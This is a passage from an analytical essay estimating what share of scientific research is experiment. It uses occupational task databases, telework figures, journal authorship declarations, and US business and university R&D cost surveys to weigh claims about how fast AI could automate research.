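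O*NET also breaks the job into about 20 detailed activities. Four of them, or about a fifth, plainly involve handling samples, bodies or equipment: analyzing biological samples, checking the physical condition of people or animals, measuring patients, and operating laboratory or field equipment. That is close to the hands-on share of the original 14 tasks.

### Sorting twelve occupations with a language model

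Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, label the tasks of 12 common research occupations. It classified each task by whether it needs only abstract reasoning, complex use of a computer but no physical presence, or physical presence. As with medical scientists, they found that much of the work requires either physical manipulation or the ability to carry out long, complicated projects.

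Counting tasks that require physical presence measures experiment better than counting tasks that fail the reasoning test, because it leaves out most planning. But it still includes some work that produces no new observations, such as teaching a class or inspecting a laboratory for safety. It also misses some work that does produce them, since an astronomer can operate a telescope from another continent and an economist can interview farmers by phone. In much of computer science, the trials that researchers call experiments would count as computer use. Forecasters have drawn up a separate task list for AI research.

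Language models can also classify what people do with AI. *Working with AI* (2025) used one to match 200,000 anonymized conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot to O*NET work activities. The most common and most successful uses involved creating, processing and communicating information. This method avoids guessing which tasks a model could do, but it misses bench work that never comes up in a chat. A scientist who dissects mice in the morning and asks Copilot about statistics in the afternoon would appear in the data only as someone who analyzes information.

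Readers criticized the labels less than what Erdil and Barnett inferred from them. Some thought the article had misidentified why people expect research to be automated early. They expected companies to automate it early because it is so valuable, whatever mix of skills it takes. They thought AI research was especially suitable because it needs no wet laboratory, tolerates failed attempts, has expensive staff, and is the job AI companies understand best.

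Others objected that the labels treat every task as either automated or not, when people and AI systems can share a task and an AI could also do the reasoning much better than any scientist. Human researchers can keep only a few things in mind at once, can think hard for only a few hours a day and take decades to train. Removing those limits might speed up research far more than a 40 percent share of tasks suggests, because a few exceptional ideas can matter more to a field than many ordinary ones.

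One of the two authors replied that technological progress depends on more than research staff, because infrastructure, tools and other people's labor make experiments possible and bring new technologies into use. The claim was that automating research alone would raise economic output by much less than automating labor in general.

That reply supports the article's economic conclusion but doesn't settle how much faster science could go. Both sides could accept every label in the table and still disagree about that, because the labels don't show how far better reasoning can make up for a shortage of experiments. Some of the labels also depended on when they were assigned. Planning a study, for example, requires coordination and a long memory, and software can improve at both without being able to do physical work.

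### Chemists and physicists

In the same recount, chemists have a much larger hands-on share. O*NET's *Chemists* lists 12 tasks, all of them core, with 857 importance points in total. Five are plainly hands-on: analyzing compounds with laboratory instruments, changing substances with heat, light or catalysts, running quality control tests, maintaining instruments, and preparing solutions. Together they account for 370 points, or 43 percent. The most important task, developing or improving products, formulas and methods, combines hands-on and other work, and counting it as experiment would raise the share to 53 percent.

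Chemists rated these tasks themselves in 2023, according to *Data sources for Chemists*, a page on My Next Move, a careers site that uses O*NET data. But not all of these chemists do research, because the occupation includes forensic chemists and people who check the quality of factory output. One of the five hands-on tasks consists entirely of such quality checks. Purchasing supplies is also a task, and its importance rating of 61 is only a little below the 73 for preparing solutions.

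*Physicists*, a careers page that reproduces O*NET's list, gives seven core tasks: calculating, expressing observations mathematically, analyzing data, reporting results, designing simulations, teaching, and writing research proposals. None of them is hands-on, so experiment's share of the core tasks is zero, which is an absurd result for physicists. Work on experimental equipment appears only among the supplemental tasks.

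The 67 percent rule can produce this result in any occupation that includes both theorists and experimenters. Suppose 60 percent of physicists spent all day building and running apparatus and the other 40 percent never touched any. Running apparatus would be supplemental, even though it filled 60 percent of the profession's hours, because fewer than 67 percent of physicists would call it relevant. Writing papers would be core even if it took each physicist only an hour a week, because they all do it. Chemists have a higher task share partly because more of them do bench work.

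One O*NET question comes closer to measuring a share of time. Respondents report how much of the job they spend using their hands to handle, control or feel objects, tools or controls. Among chemists, 16 percent answered "continually or almost continually", 12 percent more than half the time, 52 percent less than half the time, and 17 percent never. If those answers stand for 90, 70, 25 and 0 percent of working time, the average is about 37 percent. The chemists observed in the late 1950s spent 30 percent of their day setting up and using equipment. The two figures are reasonably close, but the O*NET average depends on the assumed values and may include handling things unrelated to experiments.

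Medical scientists seem to use their hands more than chemists do, with 43 percent of them answering "continually or almost continually", even though chemists have a higher share of hands-on tasks. A small sample could explain part of the gap, but a field with a higher task share need not have a higher time share.

### How many scientists could work from home

Economists used the same database to estimate how much work could continue during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) first assumed that people could do every job entirely from home, then ruled out any occupation that met at least one of 15 conditions from two O*NET surveys.

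Seven of the conditions concern the setting. They rule out an occupation if, for example, its average worker uses email less than once a month, faces disease or infection at least weekly, or wears protective equipment most of the time. The other eight rule out an occupation if a certain activity is very important to the job, such as handling and moving objects, controlling machines, inspecting equipment or dealing directly with the public. The samples are small, as the median occupation had 26 respondents per question in the first survey and 25 in the second.

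As a check, Dingel and Neiman also scored each occupation from their own general knowledge. The table compares both sets of results with the share of working hours that people in these occupations spent teleworking in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Occupations | Could work from home, by the rule | Could work from home, by the authors' judgment | Hours teleworked in 2025 |
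|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Architecture and engineering | 61% | 88% | 22% |
| Life, physical and social science | 54% | 36% | 19% |

Under the rule, people could do 54 percent of science jobs entirely from home. Dingel and Neiman describe their results as an upper bound, because the rule ignores conditions that make working from home difficult but not impossible. By their own judgment, the figure was 18 points lower for science but 27 points higher for engineering, so the rule doesn't err consistently in one direction.

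The 54 percent is the share of science jobs in occupations classified as able to work from home, and each occupation is classified as a whole. Chemists would probably fail because of their safety glasses and gloves. O*NET reports that 80 percent of them wear protective equipment every day. They would pass several of the other physical conditions on O*NET's current ratings, since handling objects and controlling machines both score below the level that counts as very important. The protective equipment alone would therefore put all of their work, including writing and data analysis, in the group that cannot be done from home. As a result, the other 46 percent of science jobs include a great deal of thinking. The 54 percent also includes social scientists who may collect new observations by phone.

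In *Work Tasks That Can Be Done from Home*, Adams, Boneva and colleagues surveyed workers in the United States and Britain and found that the share of tasks people could do at home varied considerably within occupations as well as between them. A similar survey of scientists could distinguish a computational chemist from a synthetic one, which a rule that classifies whole occupations cannot do.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics later published a modified version that dropped the email condition and required a suitable job to involve working with computers, being indoors and sitting. These changes make sense for predicting telework, but they would not bring the result closer to a count of experiments, because some experimental work, such as using a microscope, can also be done indoors while sitting.

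Scientists telework less than their work would allow. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 34 percent of people at work in science occupations teleworked for at least some of their hours and 11 percent for all of them. In one month of 2026, they teleworked for 18 percent of their hours, about the same as the 2025 average. Employers' rules and personal preference must explain much of the gap. Computing staff also teleworked for only half their hours, although by the rule they could do their whole job from home.

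The computing figure allows a rough correction. If scientists used the same proportion of their opportunities to work from home as computing staff, the 19 percent of hours they teleworked would imply that about 38 percent of their work could be done from home. The other 62 percent would include experiments, but also teaching, supervision and meetings that people prefer to hold in person, so it would be too high even as a rough estimate of the share of time spent on experiments.

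### What authors say they did

Authorship statements are closer to the research than task lists are, because they concern the people behind a particular paper. The Public Library of Science (PLOS), which publishes the journal *PLOS ONE*, requires authors to declare who did what. *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production* (Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues, 2016) analyzed the declarations in 87,002 papers from 2008 to 2013. These papers had 632,799 authorships, counting each person once for every paper they signed.

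| Contribution | Papers with at least one such author | Share of authorships | Mean years since the author's first publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzed the data | 98.7% | 50.6% | 10.5 |
| Performed the experiments | 95.2% | 49.3% | 6.8 |
| Conceived and designed the experiments | 98.2% | 45.6% | 13.2 |
| Wrote the paper | 99.4% | 45.5% | 12.6 |
| Contributed reagents, materials or analysis tools | 74.1% | 34.8% | 12.7 |

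About half of all authors performed experiments, but experiments did not necessarily take half the work, because an author who ran one test counts the same as one who spent three years at the bench. Most authors also did several things. Performing experiments makes up 21 percent of all declared contributions, including those outside the five standard categories. An even split among five categories would give 20 percent, so the figure depends as much on the number of categories on the form as on the nature of the work.

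Counting papers instead of authors is even less informative. By that measure, 95 percent of the research in these journals was experimental. The standard list had no separate category for running computations, so a team that had only simulated an epidemic might well have listed its simulations as experiments. Authors could describe other contributions in their own words, and 18 percent of the papers included such descriptions.

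The last column of the table is more useful. On average, authors who performed experiments had first published 6.8 years earlier, compared with 13.2 years for those who designed them. Performing experiments was the most common contribution for authors up to about seven years after their first publication, and the least common from about 14 years on. This supports both the career-stage explanation for the answers to *The Scientist*'s reader poll and the assumption that students and postdocs did most of the experimental work in the invented laboratory.

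Authors credited with a single task had most often performed experiments, while those who wrote the paper tended to have also designed the study and analyzed the data. If AI took over writing and analysis, it would therefore change the jobs of senior authors more than those of junior authors credited only with experiments.

### Differences between disciplines

PLOS papers are a poor sample of science as a whole. Biomedical research made up 44.3 percent of the papers that Larivière and colleagues studied, clinical medicine 43.5 percent, biology 7.3 percent and psychology 1.8 percent. Every other discipline accounted for less than 1 percent, or fewer than about 870 papers. The figures for mathematics, physics, chemistry and the social sciences cover only the work in those fields that was published in these journals.

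In biomedical research and clinical medicine, roughly 50 to 60 percent of a paper's authors took part in most of the tasks. Data analysis was the most widely shared task in those two fields and in chemistry, while writing was the most widely shared in the other nine disciplines. About 70 percent of authors took part in writing in biology, engineering, earth and space science, and health, and about 80 percent did in psychology, the social sciences, mathematics and physics. Fewer than 60 percent of authors performed experiments in each of those nine disciplines except the social sciences, where the share was higher.

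The higher figure for social science more likely reflects how teams divide their work than a greater reliance on experiment. If two economists interview farmers and write up the results together, 100 percent of the authors performed the experiment. If five of the ten authors on a biomedical paper worked at the bench, the figure is 50 percent, even though the biomedical project may have involved far more experimental labor.

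Larivière and colleagues found that biomedical and clinical teams were the most specialized. At most 10 percent of their authors took part in all five tasks, and 27 to 29 percent took part in only one. In mathematics and physics, about a quarter of authors took part in all five. Larivière and colleagues attribute the mathematics figure to smaller collaborations and the theoretical nature of the work, and the physics figure to the custom in high-energy physics that everyone involved in an experiment signs the paper, usually in alphabetical order. One such paper in 2015 had more than 5,000 authors. A physicist who declares all five tasks may therefore be sharing credit with colleagues rather than describing their usual work.

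The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), which medical journals and standards organizations introduced in 2015, solves some of these problems by dividing contributions into 14 more detailed categories. *Investigating the division of scientific labor using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Larivière, Pontille and Sugimoto, 2021) used it to study how teams divided their work on 30,054 PLOS papers from 2017 and 2018.

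CRediT's "investigation" category covers performing experiments and collecting data, so it comes close to the definition of experiment used here. Software and formal analysis have separate categories, which helps distinguish computation from experiment. However, CRediT's longer list lowers experiment's share of tasks for the same research, from one category in five to one in 14. Authors don't report hours under either system.

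### People and costs that leave no credit

Many people who carry out experiments are never listed as authors. Under the guidelines of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many medical journals follow, technical help alone does not qualify someone for authorship. A technician who ran every assay in a study might be named only in the acknowledgments, or not at all. Larivière and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that 8 to 11 percent of biomedical articles left out people who had contributed substantially, and 18 to 19 percent listed honorary authors, who had not contributed enough to qualify.

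Leaving a technician off the author list removes experimental work from the record. Adding a department head who did nothing lowers the fraction of authors who performed experiments, even though the work is the same.

In the invented laboratory, experiments took 48 percent of research hours, but the share of authors credited with experiments could be much higher. Suppose six of the seven members, all but the technician, sign a paper, and the two postdocs and three students declare that they performed experiments while the head does not. Five of the six authors, or 83 percent, would then be credited with experiments. The technician did 30 of the 115 experimental hours, so about a quarter of the experimental work would go uncredited.

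Costs are just as hard to estimate from the declarations. An author who sends a colleague a tube of antibody and an author who provides months of access to an expensive microscope can both be listed as contributing "reagents, materials or analysis tools". If the laboratory buys the antibody or pays a shared facility to use the microscope, the declaration may not mention it.

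## What companies spend research money on

Lists of tasks and authors leave out most of what an experiment costs, but company accounts include spending on materials and equipment, such as antibodies and microscopes. Companies also do most of the R&D in the United States, $765 billion of the nearly $1 trillion total in 2024, according to *Useful Stats* from SSTI, a US nonprofit that tracks innovation policy.

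The best source on how companies divide their research money is the Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey, which the US Census Bureau conducts with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Unless another year is given, the figures below are for 2023 for business as a whole and 2022 for individual industries.

### What the survey asks

The Census Bureau's *BRD-1 Business R&D Survey*, the form for BERD, has 12 lines on which companies divide the cost of the research they pay for. Three are for staff: salaries, wages and benefits; stock-based compensation; and leased or temporary workers. Six are for things and services: equipment charged to the year's expenses, materials and supplies, leases, depreciation, royalties and licensing fees, and other purchased services. Two are for research that other organizations carry out under a contract or joint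 agreement. The last is "all other costs", which includes administration and overhead. Companies are supposed to put an indirect cost there only if no other line fits.

Companies then subtract the two lines for research done by others, which leaves the research they performed themselves. They report work for customers in a separate section. NCSES adds the two together in its main cost tables, so a study that one company buys from another appears among the seller's costs, not the buyer's. This prevents double counting, but a drug company's figures therefore omit many of the experiments it pays for.

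There is no separate line for spending on experiments or computing. A company would report depreciation on servers it owns, and could report rented servers as a lease or a purchased service.

The 2023 survey sampled 46,000 companies, and 71 percent of those still eligible gave complete enough answers. Sampling error for the national total is about 0.3 percent. Differences in bookkeeping are probably a bigger problem, but NCSES publishes no estimate of their size. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)* page, the survey ended with the 2024 edition and its questions have moved to the Annual Business Survey.

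### Seventy percent for staff

The 2022 column below comes from NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. The 2023 column combines figures from NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates* for companies' own research and for work they did for others.

| Type of cost | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | 53.5% | 53.7% |
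| Stock-based compensation | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Temporary staff | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Materials and supplies | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Expensed equipment | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Depreciation | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Leases and rent | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Royalties and licensing fees | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Other purchased services | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Other | 14.7% | 12.9% |
| Total spending | $691.5 billion | $721.8 billion |

The labor share, the sum of the first three rows, was 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023, compared with 69 percent in NCSES's 2021 table. Materials, expensed equipment and depreciation, the costs most obviously connected with experiments, together made up less than 12 percent in both 2022 and 2023. The unspecified "other" category was larger than all three combined.

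Changes of a point or two between these years may not be real. During the 2023 survey some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of R&D, and NCSES did not revise the earlier figures to match.

Stock pay also complicates the labor share, because a company can give its engineers more valuable shares without anyone working an extra hour. The value of stock pay rose by 38 percent between 2021 and 2023, while salaries and benefits rose by 18 percent. Removing stock pay from both labor costs and the total lowers the 2023 labor share from 70 to 66 percent.

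The average also depends heavily on software. In 2022 the information sector, which includes software publishers and data-processing companies, accounted for 26 percent of business research spending. Labor made up 82 percent of research spending in that sector, compared with 63 percent in the rest of business. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave cognitive labor a weight of 0.7, which is close to the average for American business but too high for the industries with most of the laboratories.

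### From drugs to software

The next table gives the shares for six industries in 2022. The labor share includes stock pay, which is also shown separately. The table omits leases and royalties, which account for about 3 percent or less of spending in each industry.

| Industry | Spending | Labor share | Stock pay | Materials | Equipment and depreciation | Purchased services | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
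| Pharmaceuticals | $116.1 billion | 54% | 7% | 9% | 4% | 8% | 21% |
| Other chemicals | $9.7 billion | 65% | 1% | 8% | 6% | 3% | 15% |
| Semiconductors and electronic components | $49.3 billion | 64% | 10% | 10% | 6% | 0% | 19% |
| Semiconductor machinery | $5.4 billion | 57% | 6% | 12% | 8% | 1% | 21% |
| Aerospace | $35.4 billion | 61% | 0% | 9% | 2% | 3% | 25% |
| Software publishers | $50.3 billion | 80% | 17% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 10% |

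NCSES counts drug companies as part of the chemical industry, where they do 92 percent of the research. A labor share for "chemicals" therefore reflects drug companies almost entirely, so the second row shows the industry without them.

Software has by far the highest labor share. Stock pay explains very little of its gap with pharmaceuticals, where companies buy more of everything else. Without stock pay, the labor share would be 76 percent in software and 51 percent in pharmaceuticals, a difference of 25 points instead of 26. Stock pay explains somewhat more of the gap with aerospace, where there is almost no stock pay. Leaving it out narrows that gap from 19 points to 16.

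Materials, expensed equipment and depreciation together range from 4 percent of spending in software to 20 percent in semiconductor machinery. This is roughly what one would expect, since a programmer can build and test most products on a computer, while a company that designs a machine for etching silicon eventually has to build one. Labor shares in the two semiconductor industries were similar to these a year earlier, at 66 percent for components and 58 percent for machinery, so their order does not come from a single unusual year.

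Other differences may reflect accounting more than research. Within aerospace, "other" costs made up 29 percent of spending on aircraft but 15 percent of spending on missiles and spacecraft, while labor made up 57 percent and 69 percent, respectively. It is hard to see what engineering difference would cause this. NCSES identifies the way large defense contractors characterize and report their R&D as a known source of error. The federal government pays for much of the aerospace industry's research, including $19 billion in 2023, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*.

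Spending on materials can also be a misleading measure of experiment. Manufacturers of navigation, guidance and detection instruments did about $2.2 billion of research with their own money in 2022 and spent 8 percent of it on materials, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*. Subtracting those amounts from the industry's totals shows that materials accounted for 32 percent of the $2.0 billion of research that others paid for. The share was 34 percent in 2023, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company*. Prototypes are the most likely explanation for the difference. A company that builds a radar for a customer has to buy all the components, which cost the same however long engineers then test the radar.

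Industries also don't correspond well to scientific fields. Mathematics has no industry, and research companies in physics share a category with engineering and most of the life sciences. The closest category to economics is companies that do research in the social sciences and humanities. They spent $0.7 billion on research in 2022, with 67 percent going to labor, slightly more than at chemical companies, and 18 percent to purchased services. By the definition used here, those services count as experiment if they were interviews with households, but not if they were subscriptions to databases.

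### A second survey and a different accounting rule

BERD doesn't cover companies with fewer than ten employees, but their answers to similar questions in the Annual Business Survey provide a partial check. NCSES's *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost* reports that these companies spent $7.1 billion on research in 2023, including $1.2 billion in payments to others for R&D. Of the rest, the part comparable to BERD, 67 percent went to salaries and benefits, 9 percent to materials, and 4 percent to equipment and depreciation.

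Those shares are close to BERD's, even though the companies, the form and the survey are different. The order of industries is also similar. Salaries made up 87 percent of spending on in-house research at very small software publishers and 55 percent at biotechnology research companies. The comparison is limited because founders of tiny companies often pay themselves little, and the form has no separate line for stock.

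NCSES replaces depreciation with capital spending, as OECD rules require, to compare its total for company research spending with those of other countries. In 2023 companies recorded $26.6 billion of depreciation on research assets and bought $38.0 billion of new ones, more than 60 percent of it machinery and equipment. The conversion raises total spending from $722 billion to $733 billion and lowers the labor share by only about one percentage point.

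Across all of business, it hardly matters whether we count equipment purchases or depreciation, because different companies buy equipment in different years. The choice matters more in the hypothetical mouse project. It also matters a little more in a growing industry with a lot of equipment. Drug companies bought $8.2 billion of research assets in 2023, more than twice the depreciation they recorded in 2022. Counting the purchases instead of the depreciation would lower their labor share from 54 to about 52 percent.

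### Experiment on both sides of the ledger

Companies spend 30 percent of their research money on things other than labor. This is not the share they spend on experiments, because some labor goes into experiments and not all other spending does.

Dividing research spending into labor and non-labor costs does not separate experiment from other work. A technician's wage counts as labor, although the technician may spend nearly the whole day at the bench. US companies had about 502,000 research technicians in 2023, or 24 percent of their research employees, and another 73,000 who were leased or temporary. Scientists work at the bench too. Fees for statistics software, office rent and patent depreciation are non-labor costs, but they yield no observations.

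Labor's share of a company's research spending can also change when the company reorganizes. Suppose a laboratory pays a technician $60,000 a year to run chemical tests, then replaces the technician with an outside firm that charges the same amount for the same tests. If the laboratory reports the fee as a purchased service, its labor share falls, even though the number of experiments and the total spending haven't changed.

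A better estimate requires guessing how much of each line goes to experiment. Chemical companies other than drugmakers are a good test case because they do most of their experiments in their own laboratories, and because the Case Institute's observers recorded how industrial chemists spend their working day. The low estimate includes half the materials, a quarter of the equipment and only technicians' pay, on the assumption that only technicians work at the bench. They receive about 13 percent of all pay if they make up 24 percent of staff, as in business generally, and earn half as much as their colleagues. The high estimate includes half of all pay and every purchase that could plausibly serve an experiment, counting half of the unspecified "other". The middle estimate includes all materials and equipment, plus 30 percent of pay, because the observed chemists spent 30 percent of their working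 day setting up and using equipment.

| Type of cost | Share of spending | Experiment, low | Experiment, middle | Experiment, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 65.4% | 8.5% | 19.6% | 32.7% |
| Materials | 8.1% | 4.1% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Equipment and depreciation | 5.6% | 1.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Leases | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Purchased services | 3.2% | 0% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Royalties | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
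| Other | 15.0% | 0% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Total | 100% | 14% | 33% | 59% |

Under these assumptions, experiment accounts for between 14 and 59 percent of the chemical industry's research costs. More than half of that range comes from the first row, so knowing how chemical companies' employees spend their time would narrow it more than knowing everything about every purchase.

The middle estimate of 33 percent is close to the industry's non-labor share of 35 percent only by coincidence. Nearly three-fifths of the 33 percent is pay, and much of the 35 percent is overhead. If the companies hired more technicians and rented less office space, for instance, the first figure would rise and the second would fall.

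The low and high estimates are bounds for the industry's average, so individual laboratories may fall outside them. The middle estimate assumes that an hour at the bench costs as much as an hour at a desk. If bench hours were as cheap relative to desk hours as in the invented seven-person laboratory, it would fall from 33 percent to about 29 percent.

The same method gives a very small share of experiment for software if running computations is counted separately. Software publishers do make some new observations, such as when they watch people try out a product. But most of their materials and equipment probably aren't used for such tests, and no time study like the one of chemists shows how much of the staff's day goes to them, so a labor share of 80 percent isn't enough to tell whether experiment is a large or small part of their research.

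### Clinical trials that companies buy

Cost categories are least informative for drug development. A drug company can synthesize a compound and give it to mice in its own buildings, but it needs hospitals to test the compound in patients, and it often hires a contractor to organize the trial. The people who draw blood and measure tumors may therefore not work for the drug company.

Companies in the BERD survey reported $31 billion of costs in 2023 for Phase 1 to 3 trials that they carried out for others. These are the three stages of testing in people that normally precede a drug's approval. The amount covers work worldwide, and more than half of it is estimated because of missing answers. It is more than a quarter of the cost of all the research that these companies did or arranged for others. It also equals more than a quarter of what the pharmaceutical industry spent in 2022 on research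 performed in the United States.

Companies in all industries paid others $45 billion for research on behalf of their US operations, with 85 percent going to other American companies and less than 1 percent going directly to American universities. University hospitals that take part in trials must therefore get most of their trial money another way, probably through contractors or as payments that the drug companies report as purchased services.

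In a hypothetical trial that costs $100 million, the drug company spends $30 million on its own staff and $10 million on manufacturing the drug, and pays a contractor $60 million. The contractor spends $24 million on staff and $6 million on laboratory supplies. It pays the other $30 million to nonprofit hospitals, which spend $20 million of it on doctors and nurses. The labor share of the trial's cost, counting staff at the company, the contractor and the hospitals, is 74 percent.

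BERD covers only for-profit companies, so it excludes the hospitals' own accounts. The labor share for the same trial therefore depends on how the contractor reports its payments to the hospitals. If it reports them as contract research, the cost table leaves them out and includes only $70 million of the trial, with a labor share of 77 percent. If it reports them as purchased services, the table includes all $100 million but counts the doctors and nurses as a non-labor cost, and the labor share is 54 percent.

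Real accounts contain signs of the second kind of reporting. In 2023, purchased services made up 17 percent of biotechnology research companies' costs for work they did for others, and "other" costs made up 26 percent. For business as a whole, those shares were 4 and 13 percent. Labor made up only 46 percent of the biotechnology companies' costs, but this does not show that their research requires few people.

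Very small biotechnology companies are an even clearer case, because the Annual Business Survey reports their payments to others. They spent 40 percent of their research money on these payments and 33 percent on salaries, while small software publishers spent 3 percent on payments to others. A biotechnology company of this size may consist of a few people who plan studies, read the results and raise money, while other organizations perform the experiments. A survey of its employees' time would find almost no bench work, although experiments might account for much of its budget.

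BERD does not show how drug spending divides among the stages of development. The form combines all three phases of clinical trials on one line, which covers only trials that companies run for others. Companies reported $4.8 billion on a separate line for other medical research for customers, which would include animal studies. Trials made up 87 percent of the medical research that companies sold. The proportion must be lower for drug research as a whole, since companies do much of their early laboratory work themselves. BERD also excludes spending on trials after a drug's approval, because companies must subtract the cost of these "Phase IV" trials before they report anything else.

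The assumptions used for chemical companies put experiment at 13 to 61 percent of the pharmaceutical industry's research costs, with a middle estimate of 30 percent. That would make drug research slightly less experimental than the development of paints and plastics, which is implausible. The missing trials are an obvious reason for the low estimate. If drug companies bought another $25 billion of trials and all of that money counted as experiment, the middle estimate would rise to 42 percent. Counting all of it would overstate the share somewhat, because a contractor's bill also covers statistical analysis, reports and paperwork for regulators.

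## What universities spend research money on, by field

US universities report their research spending by scientific field, while NCSES groups company accounts by industry. Equipment, about 3 percent of the total, is the only type of cost the universities break down by field.

The figures come from the Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) Survey, an annual NCSES census of institutions that spend at least $150,000 a year on research. According to NCSES, the 2024 survey covered 925 universities and colleges, and 95 percent responded. Years in this section are fiscal years, which at most universities end in June.

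### What the survey counts

Universities report spending from research grants and from their own funds set aside for research. NSF's *FY 2025 HERD Standard Form Questionnaire*, unchanged from the year before, tells them to include start-up packages (the money a university gives new professors to start their research) and the first three phases of clinical trials. They leave out building construction and renovation, and any research that professors do during time budgeted for teaching.

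Leaving out that time matters most in fields where professors can work with little grant money. Suppose a mathematician earns $120,000, all budgeted as teaching, and has a $40,000 grant that pays for a $6,000 workstation. Equipment would be 15 percent of the mathematician's research costs in HERD. If the mathematician spends 37 percent of working time on research, the average in the survey by Myers and colleagues, counting that part of the salary would lower the share to 7 percent. HERD therefore probably overstates equipment's share of research costs in mathematics and economics.

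The table shows 2024 spending by type of cost. It is based on NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, which covers institutions with at least $1 million of research spending.

| Type of cost | Share of all spending | Share without overhead and money passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 43.8% | 63.7% |
| Equipment | 3.1% | 4.5% |
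| Software | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Other direct costs | 21.7% | 31.5% |
| Passed on to partner organizations | 8.9% | |
| Overhead | 22.3% | |
| Total | $117.6 billion | $80.9 billion |

"Equipment" here means capitalized equipment, which is expensive enough for the university to record as a long-lived asset. Overhead, labeled "indirect costs" in the survey, covers expenses that many projects share. The Association of American Universities (AAU) lists laboratory upkeep, data processing and compliance with patient safety rules as examples.

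The non-labor share in the right-hand column is 36 percent, not far from the 30 percent for American business or the 30 percent that MacAskill and Moorhouse left for everything other than labor. Equipment accounts for about an eighth of the non-labor share. Nearly all the rest is "other direct costs", which covers purchases without their own line, such as reagents, animals and travel. A 3 percent equipment share is therefore compatible with a non-labor share of about a third.

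The labor share of all university research spending is harder to estimate, because overhead and the money passed on to partners also pay for staff. The share is between 44 percent, if none of that money goes to staff, and 75 percent, if all of it does.

These proportions have hardly changed since NCSES redesigned the survey in 2010, when pay made up 42 percent of the total and equipment 3.5 percent. Equipment's share had already fallen from 6.9 percent in 1985 to 4.6 percent by 2001, according to *Expenditures of current funds for research equipment at academic institutions*. Instruments may have become cheaper relative to staff, or research may have grown fastest in fields that buy few of them, so the decline doesn't show that universities do fewer experiments.

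### Equipment by field

NCSES does not publish equipment shares by field, but they are easy to calculate from its tables. For 2024, the equipment amounts come from *Imputed amounts for total and federally financed higher education R&D equipment expenditures* and the totals from the companion table of spending by field. For 2020, the equipment amounts come from *Higher education R&D expenditures for equipment* and the totals from *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds and R&D field*.

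| Field | Research spending, 2024 | Equipment share, 2020 | Equipment share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | $2.5 billion | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Physics | $3.1 billion | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| Materials science | $0.3 billion | 7.8% | 7.1% |
| Engineering | $19.3 billion | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Astronomy | $1.1 billion | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Computer science | $4.0 billion | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Biology | $20.8 billion | 2.9% | 3.1% |
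| Mathematics | $1.2 billion | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Health sciences | $38.5 billion | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Economics | $0.8 billion | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| All fields | $117.6 billion | 3.0% | 3.1% |

Chemistry, physics and materials science rank highest in both years, though in the opposite order, and economics ranks lowest. The average for all fields is low mostly because biology and the health sciences account for half of university research spending.

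The apparent rise in the equipment share of mathematics spending may not be real. When universities leave a question blank, NCSES estimates the answer from earlier years and from similar institutions. These estimates make up 49 percent of the 2024 equipment figure for mathematics. The equipment spending that universities reported was 0.9 percent of the field's spending, about the same as in 2020.

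Computer science has the least stable share of the larger fields. It was 4.3 percent in the 2022 edition of the equipment table and 3.7 percent in the 2023 edition. Universities spent slightly less on computer science equipment in 2024 than in 2020, while their total spending on the field grew by 35 percent. Researchers may have been renting computing power, which would not count as equipment, instead of buying machines. One large purchase can also distort a single year's figures. ICF, the contractor that runs the survey, noted in its *Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) Survey Workshop* (2019) that universities had recently reported buying a supercomputer, a research ship and a giant telescope.

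Most equipment in computer science is presumably used for computation rather than experiment, so the field's 4.1 percent is not evidence that it is more experimental than biology.

The table does not rank fields by how much experiment they do. Universities spent 1.9 percent of their humanities research money on equipment in 2024, compared with 1.3 percent in the health sciences, where researchers run clinical trials. The humanities share was only 0.7 percent in 2020, so 2024 may have been an unusual year. Even so, a field with an equipment share of 1 or 2 percent could do a great deal of experiment or none.

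### A set of figures twice as high

Economists have quoted much higher shares from the same survey. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) compares scientific research with deep learning by how much each depends on capital, meaning long-lived assets such as machines. It puts capital at about 4 percent of academic research spending overall. Its figures for 2020 are 6 percent for science and engineering, 14 percent for chemistry, and 15 percent for both physics and materials science.

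The overall figure is easy to reproduce. Besiroglu and colleagues describe it as the share of direct costs, which exclude overhead, spent on equipment and software. In 2020, that share was 4.1 percent.

Besiroglu and colleagues write that they calculated the figure for each field by dividing its capital expenditure by its total research expenditure, but doing this with the NCSES tables gives figures about half as large as those they report.

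| Field, 2020 | Besiroglu and colleagues | Calculated from NCSES tables |
|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | 6% | 3.1% |
| Chemistry | 14% | 7.1% |
| Physics | 15% | 7.6% |
| Materials science | 15% | 7.8% |

Excluding overhead would explain only a small part of the gap. Direct costs were 77 percent of the total in 2020, so if chemistry's overhead were average, excluding it would raise the chemistry figure from 7.1 to 9.2 percent. Software spending is too small to make much difference.

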